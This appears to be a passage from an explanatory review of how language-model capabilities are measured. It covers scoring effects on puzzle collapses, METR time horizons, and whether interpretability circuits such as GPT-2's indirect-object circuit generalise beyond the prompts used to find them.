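Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, removing the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models mostly failed River Crossing starting at three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40, long before the output limit could matter.

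The researchers also responded to the suggestion that random sampling caused the failures. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks with the temperature at zero, and it did slightly better with sampling, solving 18% of the eight-disk puzzles. They compared solving the puzzles without a program to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

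The replies are convincing about the collapse, which begins on solvable puzzles well within the output limit. But the sweeps support only the claim that these models could not reliably carry out a few hundred moves in writing, which is narrower than the title suggests. Even that limit varies by puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the larger crossing puzzles are rare in training data, and they accept that move counts can't be used to compare different puzzles.

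### When pass/fail scoring makes a decline look sudden

A Tower of Hanoi answer passes only if every move is valid and the disks reach the right peg. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with the same probability, independently of the others, and one wrong move makes the answer fail. Its chance of solving a puzzle with *n* disks is that probability raised to the power 2^*n* − 1, the number of moves in the shortest solution.

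| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

A model that gets 99% of individual moves right in the Tower of Hanoi would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks but only 8% with eight, although it is no worse at making moves. The fall looks sudden because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and one mistake spoils the whole answer. Early first errors are also expected, since half of all first errors on a long puzzle would occur within the first 69 moves.

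A constant error rate per move probably doesn't explain the whole collapse, however. If "almost always" means Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved at least 95% of the five-disk puzzles, the same accuracy per move would let it solve at least about 65% of the eight-disk puzzles. But when Shojaee and colleagues examined its written reasoning on puzzles with eight or more disks, almost none of the solutions it tried were right. Its accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzles grew.

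The counting collapse is also too abrupt to come from a constant error rate. If a model had the same small chance of losing track at every letter, its success rate would fall from 80% to 20% over a range twice as long as the length at which it succeeds half the time. The range Dai and Fan observed was typically a tenth of the capacity.

Scoring only exact answers can hide how much of a skill remains. Past its boundary, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact count in only nine of 56 replies, but it got the last digit right in 49 of the 56. Of its 47 wrong answers, 32 were exactly 100 too low. A test that scored only the last digit would have shown little decline at these lengths.

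The same effect can make progress between models look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues warned about this in 2023, as Dai and Fan note. On a task with 50 steps, raising the accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raises the share of tasks completed from 8% to 61%. Testers can check whether a change is really sudden by recording how many steps were right, where the first error came, or how far the answer was from the correct one. Pass/fail scoring is still the right measure for someone who needs the whole answer, since a program with one wrong line may be useless.

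### A boundary measured in human time

Software tasks have no obvious equivalent of the number of disks, so METR uses the time that skilled people need to complete them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a fitted curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less. The original version of the curve is

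log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *t* is the human time and *α* and *β* are fitted separately for each model. The 50% horizon is the time at which log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*.

The threshold matters even more here than in the earlier example, because the curve uses the logarithm of time. If *β* is 0.7 and the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 3 hours and the 99% horizon is less than 8 minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks would greatly change the result.

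A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Equal proportional increases in human time don't always mean equal increases in difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, using a curve that can bend to fit the data. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than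 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

A test can locate the limit of a capability only if it includes enough tasks beyond that limit. In January 2026, METR acknowledged that its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026). Soon afterwards, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

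In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. METR measures time horizons on mostly software tasks with clear instructions, and it expects horizons for other kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

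## Does an explanation of a model's inner workings hold beyond the prompt it came from?

With the tests described so far, researchers infer a model's method from its answers. They can also look inside the network for the parts that produce an answer, but an explanation drawn from one type of prompt may not hold for others.

### How researchers find a circuit

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with many layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the words it copies from. Every head and block adds its output to a running total that later layers use as input. A circuit is a set of these parts, or of the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour.

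To find a circuit, researchers choose a behaviour, write a template that generates many prompts, and intervene on the network while it runs. The usual intervention is activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs. For the pen problem, it could go like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, with 4 boxes, and store the output of every part. The answer is 19.
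2. Run it on a version with 7 boxes. The answer is 37.
3. Run the 7-box version again, but replace one part's output with the stored output from the 4-box run.

If the answer moves towards 19, that part carries information about the number of boxes. Researchers score every part or connection this way, or with a faster approximation, and average the scores over all the prompts. They then keep the highest-scoring ones until the circuit alone reproduces most of the model's behaviour. Faithfulness measures how much it reproduces:

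faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty)).

Here *m* is how strongly the network favours the right answer over a wrong one, and "empty" is the network with the whole circuit switched off too. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model. A score above 1 means it does better than the model, which is a bad sign because the circuit is meant to explain what the model does.

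The choice of prompts limits what this method can find. Both pen prompts say "gives away", so a part that responds to the verb produces nearly the same output in both runs, and swapping its outputs changes little. The resulting circuit might explain how the model multiplies but leave out what makes it subtract. A researcher won't notice this omission without also trying prompts that say "finds".

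A circuit found by averaging over a set of prompts can have a high faithfulness score even when the model doesn't handle all of them in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed simple sums with a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for sums had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on the sums, so the two tasks rely on largely different parts of the model. Yet a single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. About 98% of its connections came from one or both of those circuits.

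### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

One of the best-studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and the model favoured the right name over the other in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

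They described the model's method as three steps:

1. Find all the names: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that appears more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

They attributed these steps to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that John's name is repeated, others keep later heads from attending to it, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit also has backup heads, which copy the name only when researchers disable the heads that normally do so.

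Wang and colleagues checked whether the circuit performs as well as the model, whether it includes every head that matters, and whether it needs every head it includes. They reported that it failed the most demanding of these tests. They also left the MLP blocks running throughout, and disabling all the blocks after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. Their evidence supports the claim that 26 heads are mainly responsible for choosing between two names in sentences from these templates. As Bayat Makou and colleagues note, later papers often refer simply to "the IOI circuit", after the initials of the task, a name that includes none of these conditions.

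### Sentences that repeat both names

If the circuit follows these three steps, it should have no name left to output when both names appear twice, because it discards repeated names. To test this, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote such sentences by adding, before John hands over the drink, that Mary was happy. In another version, Mary also sits on a bench, so her name appears three times. If the circuit suppresses the most repeated name, it should answer "John".

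The table shows how strongly the model and the circuit favoured Mary over John. Each number is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of Mary's probability to John's, so 3.5 means Mary is about 33 times as likely as John.

| Mentions of Mary | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

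The circuit kept working on sentences where it should have failed according to the three-step account, and it did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace the outputs of everything outside it with averages, which removes information specific to the prompt. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeats receive input only from John's second mention. With the other inputs cut off, these heads always flag John, the wrong answer, so the circuit picks Mary however often her name appears.

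The whole model doesn't have this advantage, and one of its key heads splits its attention about equally between the two repeated names. The model still favoured Mary in about 89% of the sentences that mention her twice. To find out how, Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new sentences. All 26 heads reappeared, with 10 extra connections from Mary's second mention and 10 more from her third. These circuits recovered a little under 80% of the model's preference for Mary. The model did better when Mary's name came first, and one early head attends mostly to whichever name comes first, which may help the model choose between the two names.

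Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is true of the list of heads but not of the three-step explanation, which yields no answer for one set of sentences and the wrong answer for the other. Because the circuit scored high, the researchers would have missed this problem if they had not compared its scores with the whole model's.

### Circuits that change with the prompt

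In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object sentence instead of averaging across sentences. The circuits fell into clear clusters, which depended heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller details of wording in Pythia-160M, another small model. The same attention heads received different signals in different clusters, so a list of heads would not have shown the difference.

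*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar dependence on templates when GPT-2 small matches verbs to their subjects. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, it concludes that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal".

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. To measure how well the circuits transfer, they tested each one on related variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the one found for that variant, by more than sampling noise could explain.

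| Task | Worked in both directions | Worked in one direction | Worked in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs, or 32%, worked in both directions. The box task supplied 101 of the pairs, so the overall rate mostly reflects that task. In the other three tasks, 15 of 35 pairs worked in both directions.

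Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for naming the object mentioned first had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. If a transfer works in only one direction, one variant may need everything the other needs and something more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different methods for variants of one task.

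### Different connections, the same method

Circuits found from different prompts can have different connections even when the model's method hasn't changed. Networks often carry the same information along several routes. If either of two connections is enough, removing one has little effect, so a search that prunes unneeded connections may drop one and then have to keep the other. A slight difference in the prompts can change which one it keeps.

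Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the circuits that five Pythia models use to continue a repeated sequence, for example by following A B C D … A B C with D. They filled the sequences with words from one of four frequency bands, or with a mixture, and searched three times per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had on average 39% of their combined connections in common, and two from different bands had 37%. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the circuits specialise by word frequency.

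Connections that appeared in only one condition also helped in the others. When the researchers added them to the connections that all conditions shared, the accuracy gain in the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain in the condition where they appeared.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers either to copy the answer from the prompt or to recall it from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first symbol. In six of these models, disabling parts of the network confirmed that copying and recall used different parts. Circuits for the same rule were almost perfectly interchangeable, while connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is a good control, although copying and table lookup differ much more than two ways of solving a word problem might.

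When scoring a circuit, researchers often keep every outgoing connection of every part in it, including connections the search rejected. In the study's largest model, this raised the accuracy of the shared connections by 85 percentage points.

### What a stability guarantee covers

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that a circuit will survive small changes to the set of example prompts. Their method deletes examples at random, runs an existing search on those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a connection only if nearly all the runs include it. With 99.9% confidence, the same connections would remain if someone added, removed or swapped up to *r* examples, where

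*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*)/log *p*, rounded down.

Here *p* is the chance of deleting each example and *τ* is the share of runs that must agree. If *p* is 0.6 and *τ* is 0.95, the guarantee covers only one change (*r* = 1). Covering five changes at the same *τ* would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large set.

The certified circuit for GPT-2 small was fully accurate on indirect-object sentences using 13% of the model's connections, while the uncertified one used 30%. But if all the examples come from one template, a guarantee that covers five changes is little evidence of how the circuit will do on another template. Anani and colleagues warn that people could misread certified explanations as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

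### Why these findings are compatible

The studies changed different things about the prompts and compared different things about the circuits.

| Study | What changed | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Name order and wording | Signals between parts | Distinct clusters |
| Rai and colleagues | Complexity, syntax or subject matter | Faithfulness on the other variant | 32% of pairs worked both ways |
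| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Connections, and accuracy in other conditions | Different connections, similar function |
| Anani and colleagues | A few example prompts | Which connections remain | Guaranteed stability |

Using rarer words doesn't change what a model must do to copy a sequence, so we expect its method to stay the same. But asking about the eighth object instead of the first may well require a different method.

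The researchers also differ in how much loss of accuracy they accept. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were right on 92% of sequences with more common words, while circuits from the bands of more common words were right on only 72% of sequences with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits and still conclude that the method is the same. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this gap would probably count as transfer in only one direction.

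Rai and colleagues also cite low overlap as evidence of different methods. Pairs for which transfer failed in both directions shared a median of 45% of their connections, compared with about 55% for other pairs. Given the Pythia results, this is weak evidence, and the failed transfers matter more.

High overlap between two tasks' circuits doesn't prove that the tasks use the same method either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and blocks overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and school science questions, but that circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks.

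### Can internal evidence separate a skill from a memorised pattern?

Sahin and colleagues studied this question using false-belief stories. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching version, a photographer takes a picture before the truck moves. A third version is Python code in which a variable holds a copy of a list and so keeps the old values when the list changes. Each version has a control in which the belief, photograph or variable is up to date. If a model had memorised how false-belief stories end, we would expect it to use mechanisms specific to those stories.

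Patching each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5 14B showed that one group, in the middle layers, responded to whether a belief was out of date, regardless of which answer was right. A largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. The heads that mattered for detecting an outdated belief were mostly the same in the other versions. Across all heads, the sizes of the patching effects correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, and at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

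They then measured how the activity of 22 middle-layer heads differed between outdated and up-to-date cases, and added that difference to the heads' activity while the model answered other prompts. The difference from photographs shifted answers about beliefs 111% as much as the difference from beliefs did, and the difference from code shifted them 75% as much. Shuffling the changes among the heads had almost no effect. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker, with only 36% of the effect of code's own difference.

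The model relies on the same heads for Python code as for the stories, which is hard to explain by memorised story endings. The study is therefore good evidence that several kinds of problem share a mechanism, and against recall tied to the stories. It doesn't show how widely the model can use that mechanism, because the researchers tested only three story templates and one code template. They accept that the model may still follow very abstract templates or have other machinery specific to beliefs.

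The result is also compatible with the failures on stories about transparent containers. The middle-layer heads carry a signal that a belief is out of date, but earlier parts of the network must compute that signal from the story. If those parts don't register that Alice can see inside a container, the model may answer wrongly even though the later mechanism works properly.

Internal evidence did less well in a case where the researchers knew how they had trained the models. *Beyond Accuracy: Introducing a Symbolic-Mechanistic Approach to Interpretable Evaluation* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) describes two copies of a small model trained to write database queries. The researchers gave only one copy each database's table and column names during training. The other had to rely on patterns in the questions, but it still got 93.5% of the names right.

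The researchers used patching to check whether changing a name affected a model's preferred answer, whether a single layer carried the effect, and whether that layer was the same across examples. The copy of the model trained with the names passed all three checks on 76% of examples, and the copy trained without them passed on 59%. The researchers argue that these checks reveal a weakness that accuracy scores do not show. But because the copy trained without the names still passed on most examples, a pass on one example is weak evidence that a model uses the intended method.

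Ordinary tests separated the two copies at least as well as the internal checks did. When each copy was tested as it was trained, the one trained with the names got 94% of whole queries exactly right and the other got 72%, a gap of 22 points compared with 17 for the internal checks. Hiding the names cut the first copy's score from 94% to zero, which is strong evidence that it used them.

Evidence about a model's inner workings can also suggest where to look for failures. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma 2 2B adds two numbers of up to eight digits. The circuits fell into groups that depended partly on whether the first or second number was longer, so Sun expected the model's accuracy to depend on the order of the numbers, although a general method for addition should work equally well either way. Accuracy did depend on the order.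 For some lengths the difference was more than 20 percentage points, and the model generally did better with the longer number first.

### How to test an explanation

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit for the pen problem and concludes that the model multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third. The kinds of variants that test a capability claim can also test this explanation.

1. State what the explanation covers: the model, the templates, the range of numbers, and the differences between the prompts used for patching.
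2. Repeat the search on fresh prompts from the same templates. This is an identity control for the circuit. Connections that appear in only one run may be noise or may have substitutes.
3. Test the circuit on templates kept out of the search. Keep only the connections that the search selected, and compare the circuit's answers with the whole model's.
4. Predict a failure before running the test. If the explanation is right, putting "Mia is 9 years old" at the start should make the whole model answer 50, and changing "gives away" to "finds" should leave its answer at 19.
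5. Predict what will happen when the circuit is disabled. The model should fail the pen problem but still be able to say who bought the pens.

If the model answers 19 despite the mention of Mia's age, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, even if the circuit was faithful on the original prompts. If it answers 50, that is much stronger evidence for the explanation than another 19 would be, because few other explanations predict that particular mistake.
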